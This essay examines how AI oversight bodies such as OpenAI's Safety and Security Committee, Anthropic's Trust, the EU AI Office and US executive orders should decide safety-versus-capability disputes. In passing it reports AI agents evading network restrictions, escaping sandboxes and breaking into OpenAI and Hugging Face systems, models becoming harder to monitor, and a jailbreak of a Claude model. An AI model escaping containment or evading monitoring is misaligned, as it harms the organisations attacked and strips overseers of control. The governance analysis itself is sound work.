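# How oversight bodies for AI should decide disputes between safety and capability

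## What is a safety-versus-capability dispute, and what must a body have to settle one?

A safety-versus-capability dispute is a disagreement over how much risk to accept in order to have a more capable AI system, or to have one sooner. Most concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Only a few companies build them. The parties to these disputes are those companies' executives, researchers, and safety staff, along with governments and outside critics. An oversight body is a standing group with a defined mandate to review such disputes. Some can make decisions that bind a developer, while others can only advise it. They include committees inside companies, government agencies, and boards or verifiers that the industry pays for.

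The leading developers accept that both delaying AI and rushing it can do harm. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" and that building it too fast is "reckless". OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave a single aim in its essay *People must remain in control of the future*, keeping people in charge of their own future, as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. So the parties to a dispute often want the same things but disagree about how much of one to give up for another.

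Events in 2026 made it harder to put off settling these differences. Between May and July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got around network restrictions during training and testing at OpenAI and broke into parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) responds to the episode by asking who, inside or outside a company, could have stopped the work.

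### The forms a dispute takes

Some disputes are about training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was running it. In November, Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model from that month to January. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

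A finished model can do harm before it reaches any customer, because developers use their own models to build the next ones. A dispute can therefore be about internal use. Anthropic, for example, now plans to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The most familiar disputes are over whether to release a model. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

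A developer can also release a model but restrict some of its functions. It might allow requests to repair faulty code but block requests to write an attack. The dispute is then over how much legitimate work the block should be allowed to hinder. A developer can hardly use this compromise if it publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power.

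The last form arises when researchers find a design that performs better but leaves staff less able to follow what the model is doing. It is easy to miss because it looks like an ordinary engineering choice. Mathur reports that Anthropic has begun to assess how well it can monitor significant algorithmic advances before it uses them in training. OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

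### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer wants to release a model that scores 48% on a test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer's safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous ability to safeguards and decisions, sets the limit at 50%. Safety staff want a 60-day delay to strengthen the safeguards. The delay would lose 1 unit of benefit. A serious misuse of the model would do harm equal to 100 of those units, and experts estimate a 0.5% to 2% chance of one if the developer releases now.

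Suppose for simplicity that 60 days of work would remove the risk altogether. The expected harm from releasing now is the probability times 100, or between 0.5 and 2 units, and the delay is worthwhile if the probability is above 1%. The experts' range extends on both sides of that threshold. If the work would only halve the risk, the threshold doubles to 2%, the top of the range.

### Facts and values

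Two people who disagree about the 60 days may disagree about how likely the misuse is, which is a question of fact, or about how much harm is worth accepting for how much benefit, which is a question of value. The table shows the expected harm the delay would avert, in invented units, under three views of how heavily a serious misuse should count. The delay is worthwhile wherever the figure is above 1.

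| Weight given to a serious misuse | Probability 0.5% | Probability 1% | Probability 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 100 units | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 250 units | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |

With the weight at 100, everything turns on the probability, and a panel of cyber experts is the right group to ask. But a person who sets the weight at 40 will release, and a person who sets it at 250 will wait, wherever in the range the experts end up. More testing of the model will not bring those two together. Nor does skill in computer security give anyone special standing to say which of them has the weight right. (The weight is itself partly factual, since it depends on how much damage an attack would do. What remains is how to compare that damage with the benefits people would lose by waiting.)

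Real disputes mix questions of fact and value, which take some work to tell apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that with the right choices developers can make the risks very small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts about AI, objected in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that very small risk requires many years of slowdown. He thinks this is far longer than the US lead over China, and so probably requires an international deal. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. The disagreement seems mostly factual, though it sounds like a clash of values. Lifland too would resume development, slowly, if China proved determined to race regardless. He and Amodei differ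 chiefly on how long the technical problem will take to solve and what other countries would agree to.

The same week, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised a different kind of question, about how much smarter than people AI should be allowed to become. He wrote that society will have to decide how much it is "comfortable with", NDTV Profit reported. Experts can estimate what would happen at each level, but they cannot measure how comfortable people ought to be. Deciding whether to publish a frontier model's weights requires both expert estimates and a judgment about what people should accept, and Ball calls it a matter of "both technocracy and politics".

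A body may therefore be fit to settle one half of a dispute and unfit to settle the other. The International AI Safety Report, in which more than 100 experts summarise the evidence on AI risk, helps with the facts, but even there it has limits. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, points out that the experts could not say whether companies' safety frameworks reduce risk, because nobody has the means to evaluate them. A legislature has a better claim to decide how much weight to give a serious misuse, but would be a poor judge of whether a score of 48% is accurate. Drawing on older work about environmental regulation, Wallsten notes that bodies working between science and policy have to answer to both.

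The division is less clear than the table suggests. Amodei stresses that the size of the risk depends on what developers do, so an expert needs to know which safeguards will be in place to estimate a probability. The parties may also mean different things by "AI safety". Wallsten counts at least four meanings, from research on making systems pursue the intended goals to the design of institutions. People who use the phrase differently can argue for a long time without disagreeing about any fact or value.

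### What a body needs

To settle a dispute, a body needs jurisdiction, information, a standard for deciding, the power to order a stop, and accountability to others. Rosenbacke and colleagues derive a similar list from theories of governance. They add independence and time, because a body that depends on the developer, or that reaches its view after the model has shipped, controls very little whatever its formal powers. They argue by analogy with banking, aviation and other fields, and three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions. The list is sensible, but nobody has tested it on AI developers.

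Jurisdiction means that the body's mandate covers the decision when it is made. A body that reviews only releases would have had no authority over Anthropic's postponed training run or its 14-day wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that by the time a release comes up for review, potentially hundreds of earlier decisions may have made it inevitable. Defining what the mandate covers is also a problem. Ball argues that overseers should look at the company as a whole rather than "the model", since developers adjust their models almost weekly.

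Information is harder to get than access. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026, but nobody there understood what it meant until an audit in July. Outsiders are in a worse position. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post in the newsletter Tech Trenches, complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pre-training and that nobody outside will see the new one. The post concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That disclosure is decent evidence that a delay took place, but it doesn't help an outsider judge whether six weeks was enough.

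A decision standard is the test that the body applies once it has the information. Without one, its decisions are hard to predict and hard to criticise afterwards. Amodei said he could extend Anthropic's delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That may well be a sincere test, but Anthropic both sets it and decides whether it has been met.

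Standards come in two broad kinds. A bright-line rule sets a limit in advance, and crossing it triggers a fixed consequence whatever the circumstances. In the invented case, the rule is the 50% limit, so a model that scores 48% may be released. Case-by-case balancing decides each dispute by weighing its expected harms and benefits. A body that used balancing would ask whether the probability of misuse is above 1%, and would treat the score only as evidence of that probability. OpenAI's proposal draws on both kinds. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold, but interpreting the standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment", according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

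Stop authority is the power to halt or delay training, internal use or release. Evaluators who can only warn or publish do not have it, and in October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no frontier developer that had described who outside the company could stop any of these activities. A body may also have the power and not use it. They cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about it for years, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. They would therefore count the power to stop as real only once someone has exercised it or tested it under independent observation.

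The body also needs someone to check it. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that accountability requires both answerability, the duty to explain a decision, and the possibility of consequences if the explanation is poor. They would also have reviewers judge the decision rather than its outcome. In the invented case, even if the true probability of serious misuse is 2%, 98 releases out of 100 will pass without it, so a body judged by results would nearly always look wise for approving a release. A body that refused would have a visible loss of 1 unit and usually no visible benefit.

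### Advising, auditing, arbitrating and regulating

People use the word "oversight" for at least four jobs, including advising and auditing. An adviser gives an opinion that the developer may ignore. An auditor checks conduct or results against an existing standard and reports what it finds. In the invented case, an auditor could confirm that the score is 48% and say whether the developer ran the test properly, but it would not judge the 60 days unless the standard mentioned them.

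An arbitrator decides a dispute between particular parties, and the decision binds them because they agreed beforehand to accept it. It could order the delay, refuse it, or settle on 30 days. A regulator makes or applies rules for every developer within its reach, including those that never agreed to them, and has legal power to enforce them. It could lower the limit from 50% to 45% for everyone, which an arbitrator could not do. One organisation may do several of these jobs, and people are often confused about which one it is doing. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the "embedded evaluators" to whom Anthropic has promised the access of an employee are closer to auditors than to bank supervisors, because they have no power to act on what they find.

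An oversight body can gain some authority by agreement, without any law. When the United States had no central bank, New York's banks belonged to a clearing house that inspected members when rumours spread about them, published its findings, and suspended or expelled any that failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer it as a model for how AI oversight might begin, but they note that a contract binds only those who sign it. A developer that could lose years of work by obeying an order to stop has a strong reason to leave the agreement.

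A body could have all five things it needs and still face the objection that the decision does not belong to it. Legitimacy is a body's right to decide, or people's belief that it has that right. If a company committee with complete information and the power to stop a release chose to release in the invented case, it would be deciding how much the risk of a cyberattack should count on behalf of potential victims who had no part in choosing the committee. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, concede something close to this when they write that laboratories alone should not determine how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

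## Who decides inside AI companies, and have they said no?

At the leading AI developers, executives ordinarily decide whether to release a model. The companies differ in whether anyone can overrule them. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has published power to do so. It is a committee of the board of the non-profit that controls the company. Because of a lawsuit, outsiders know more about the SSC than about its counterparts at other companies, so most of the evidence on whether such bodies ever refuse a release concerns OpenAI.

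### The path of a release decision at OpenAI

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety framework, staff first test a new model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI research. They compare the results with two capability thresholds, High and Critical, each of which calls for a set response. They then write up what the model can do and which safeguards are in place.

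Their findings go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own senior staff. The group judges which threats to plan for, whether the model has crossed a threshold, and whether the safeguards are good enough, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by five staff members of two non-profits critical of OpenAI's restructuring. The group only advises on the release itself. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

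The SSC comes last. Company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it and the full board can delay a launch until the leaders have addressed its concerns, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, described a safety review at each stage from training to deployment. The SSC oversees these reviews, and the Safety Advisory Group may take part in them.

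In the hypothetical case of the model that scores 48% against a limit of 50%, OpenAI's staff would report that the model was under the limit, the Safety Advisory Group would probably agree, and the chief executive could release it. The 60-day delay would happen only if he chose it or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) insisted on it.

The Safety Advisory Group's place in this process is less secure than it looks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain points out that this narrower policy omits the group's responsibilities. OpenAI risks legal penalties in California if it breaks the newer policy, but the group's role seems to depend on OpenAI's willingness to keep following the older one.

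### The SSC's members and legal basis

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair when OpenAI made the SSC an independent board committee in September 2024. The other members then were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman stepped down from the committee that year (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

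Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined its board on 8 September 2026, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on 9 September, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

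The SSC's powers have some legal backing. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In return, OpenAI made 20 concessions, recorded in a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said his office had secured, among other things, the priority of safety.

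Several of the concessions concern the SSC. It must be a committee of the non-profit's board, with a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but may observe the company board's meetings. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They seem to have added permanence, since OpenAI could no longer abolish the committee without breaking its agreements with two states.

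The agreements also include a standard of sorts. When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. This rules out one bad reason for releasing a model, but a director who thinks delaying a release would cause deaths and one who thinks rushing it would cause them could both appeal to the mission in good faith.

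### Two requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The answer came out on 12 May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the case in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. According to the transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or data before its final review, and that this had ended up causing a delay. He also said that it had met no pushback. (The jury sided with Altman, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, but its task was to decide Musk's claims and not to assess the committee.)

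By September 2026 OpenAI had not said which models the two requests concerned, how long the delays lasted, what worried the committee, or what changed before release. The number two is hard to interpret without those details, because a week's wait for a missing test result and a three-month wait for new safeguards would each count as one. A low number could mean that staff fixed problems before the committee met, leaving it little to object to, or that the committee saw too little to know when to object.

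Still, the chair's sworn testimony is decent evidence that the committee has done more than approve what management sends it. The SSC also seems to pass Rosenbacke and colleagues' test for a real power to stop, at least for short delays, since it has used that power. But Kolter described the committee as requesting delays, although the agreements allow it to require them. Management agreed both times, so it is not yet known what would happen if management refused.

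OpenAI itself made the stops that outsiders know more about, such as the halt to GPT-6.1 Astra's rollout. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around a network block on 20 September. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It is unclear what part the SSC played in these decisions.

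The same is true of GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Shortly before the launch, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had paused some of the work on Astra, had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and planned to release the model soon. It attributed none of these steps to the SSC. If the committee's right of approval works as the agreements describe, the committee must at least have let the release go ahead. There seems to be no public statement of what it asked for or decided.

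### Doubts about the committee

Not For Private Gain first questions the SSC's capacity. The committee's members are part-time, and the report found no public evidence that the non-profit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Under the 2025 agreements the company must give the non-profit the people and resources it reasonably needs, but the contract that sets this out is not public. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode, who co-wrote the report, had told O'Brien a year earlier that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. A part-time committee without staff has to rely on briefings from the people whose decisions it reviews, so I expect it would miss things they miss.

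The paper also cites testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the non-profit and the company. He said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization". The paper takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the non-profit as an overseer. That may read too much into the remark, since Taylor had been asked about staff for safety research.

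A second worry is that the two boards are nearly the same. When the report came out, Kolter was the only non-profit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The other SSC members were therefore reviewing decisions they shared responsibility for as company directors. Under the agreements, OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name another director who would serve only on the non-profit's board, and the authors complained that it had not done so. Christiano's appointment appears to have met that requirement because, according to Raj, he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. If the four earlier SSC members have all stayed, three of the committee's five members still sit on both boards.

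The scope of the committee's authority may be the most serious problem. Its right of approval covers actions "relating to safety and security", and OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution that would show what this includes. The committee can clearly halt a release, but it is much less clear that it could stop a training run or forbid a design that makes a model harder to monitor.

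The break-in at Hugging Face shows why this gap matters. On 27 June 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Employees made these decisions during testing, with no release pending, so a committee that reviews only releases would have had no say. Not For Private Gain says it does not know whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident.

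The SSC also depends on what employees are willing to tell it. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking to the press and said they had dealt with outside organisations only as their jobs required. The letter gives one side of a dispute, and the three could not measure how widespread the fear was. But Korbak had helped to find out why Astra-class models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, and the SSC needs to hear from people like him because it has no staff of its own.

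On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the company and the non-profit under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has tested the allegations yet. If they are true, the SSC either did not know that staff were ignoring company policy or failed to stop them.

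### Earlier failures at OpenAI

Before the SSC existed, OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed new models. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the Musk case that Altman once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip that board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. If Murati is right, a manager could get around the review simply by telling a colleague that it did not apply.

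The non-profit's directors also had trouble getting information. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication to them, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for another of Musk's companies, so her testimony calls for some caution. But Courthouse News reported that other former directors and a safety employee also said they had raised concerns about safety processes.

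In November 2023 the directors used their strongest power and dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and giving little further explanation. Their legal right to do so was hardly in question. But within days nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Murati, the interim chief executive the board had appointed, pressed the directors for a fuller justification and wanted Altman back. She testified that she had feared "the company completely blowing up". Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The fourth, D'Angelo, became one of the SSC's first independent members.

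This dispute was about a chief executive's candour, so it is an imperfect guide to what would happen if the SSC blocked a model. Delaying one release threatens employees and investors much less than losing the company's leader. Still, the directors lost because the people affected by their decision would not accept it, and the directors had not given them reasons to. A committee that blocked a valuable model without explanation could meet similar resistance. If it explained the delay well, staff might take its side. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a 2026 petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, which suggests that such a delay would now have support inside the company.

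### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to the SSC is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Christiano was one of the first trustees. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the directors, and over time a majority. In 2025, for instance, they used this power to put Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings on the board. A large enough majority of the shareholders can change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

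The Trust has no published veto over training or release. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to proceed, and shared their decision with the board and the Trust before going ahead. Trustees who disagreed could try to persuade the directors or, in the end, replace them. That could change the company's course over a year or two, but it would be a clumsy way to stop a release due next week. Because a majority of the board can replace the chief executive, the Trust's influence could in principle extend well beyond releases. OpenAI's non-profit has both a veto and the power to appoint the company's directors.

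The other three companies' 2025 policies kept these decisions closer to management. Google DeepMind assigned the review of dangerous capabilities to internal councils of senior staff. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates made the final decision to deploy a frontier model. At Meta, a leadership team could approve a release, ask for more testing, or require more safeguards. Any of these groups may have refused a release without announcing it, but none of the three policies set up a body outside management with the SSC's power to halt a release.

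### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. This resembles financial auditing, in which managers keep the books, an outside firm checks them, and a committee of directors deals with its findings. OpenAI could presumably count the SSC as its committee, while a board committee on AI safety would be a larger change for Google and Meta. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a committee or auditor that a company ignored could not rely on it in court.

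OpenAI has taken the most visible step since, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the assessments support its commitments under the accord. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

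Critics doubt that the assessors will see enough. Altman had promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or other reasons and will choose which employees Apollo may speak to. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly meets the accord but falls short of Altman's promise. He still welcomes it because the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

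Apollo plans to publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. The reports could ease the SSC's shortage of independent information if the committee reads them in time to use them.

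## What can governments stop or order?

A company committee has only the powers its company has granted or agreed to. A government can act against a developer's wishes if a law covers the decision, but few laws in force in 2026 deal with frontier models directly. The European Union has such a law, but its officials have barely begun to use the wide powers it gives them. The United States has no federal equivalent, yet an order from its Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026.

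### The European Commission's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Those developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025. According to the Commission's help desk for the Act, they must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and they must assess and reduce its systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harm to the public). The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For the first year, the AI Office received information and held talks about compliance, but it could not enforce anything.

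Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to correct a failing or reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, wherever the developer has its headquarters, and fine a company for refusing to answer a request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

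The Commission normally begins by sending the developer questions. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline for the reply. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. A developer can appeal a fine to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

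Developers do not need permission to release a model. The developer of the hypothetical model that scores 48% against a limit of 50% could release it without waiting for the European Commission to respond. The Commission's AI Office would probably know that the model existed and could ask about the test, but the Commission would have to justify a restriction to get the 60-day delay.

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent two sets of information requests. Mondaq reports that one set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

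On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A duty to report incidents is of limited use then, because developers can report only the incidents they notice.

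Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Citing unnamed people, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

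Any proceedings would have to settle whether the Act covers accidents during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about this. The Act exempts some research done before a product reaches the market. But KultureGeek points out that Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, and Bloomberg's sources suggested that the escapes could count as a failure to do so. That reading seems reasonable and could support a fine, but it would do less to stop a dangerous experiment, since restricting sales in Europe doesn't halt a training run or an internal test.

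The AI Office may also have too few people. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which created a voluntary federal review for models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director consults other officials and relies on a classified test of cyber ability. The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with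 officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days end when the first trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does, though people often describe this as a review before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, and there is no minimum. If the invented model counted as covered, the review would take up at most half of the 60 days the safety staff want, and officials who agreed with the staff could not order the rest. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licence or approval for new models. It also creates no legal right against the government, so a developer cannot use it to appeal the NSA's designation.

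The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss risks if developers decline to take part, if the government defines covered models narrowly, or if the time is too short. It also notes that the order continues a shift in federal policy from AI safety to security. Because the test measures cyber ability, a model that was poor at hacking would probably not qualify for review, even if staff could no longer monitor its reasoning.

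The press first reported the plan a month before the order. At the time, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. The government could already test models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under voluntary agreements with five developers. Hatheway also objected that the companies under review would help design the process.

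The process has still had consequences. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners at the White House's request. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Altman wrote that he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). A developer has reason to comply with such a request if it thinks the government will otherwise find a way to compel it, and the Commerce Department gave the industry grounds to think so ten days after the executive order.

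### The order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no practical way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone.

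According to Gold, the government acted after a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak reportedly gave Fable abilities close to those of Mythos. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details. Based on what officials had told it, the company believed the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

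A senior official instead blamed the company's response to the problem, saying it had damaged the government's trust in the company, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth, because neither the jailbreak report nor the government's assessment of it is public.

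On 26 June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos to some trusted US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day. Accounts of the shutdown therefore differ on whether it lasted 18 or 19 days. The department had announced no deadline for itself and no test that the models had to pass.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The order was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Kessler said such letters do not need formal approval from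 the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The Commerce Department could therefore act quickly, without anyone outside it having to agree that the evidence was good enough.

The legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from anywhere. The department also had to treat the use of a model as an export. Under its rules, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so giving a foreign employee the model's weights would probably qualify. But an ordinary user only receives answers to questions and never sees the weights or the code, and the bureau had said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

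The government's best reply may be that foreign developers can extract some of Claude's abilities by training their own models on large numbers of its answers, a practice known as distillation. According to the essay, this is unlikely to work. People can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner as an export. This argument seems strong, though no court appears to have ruled on it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

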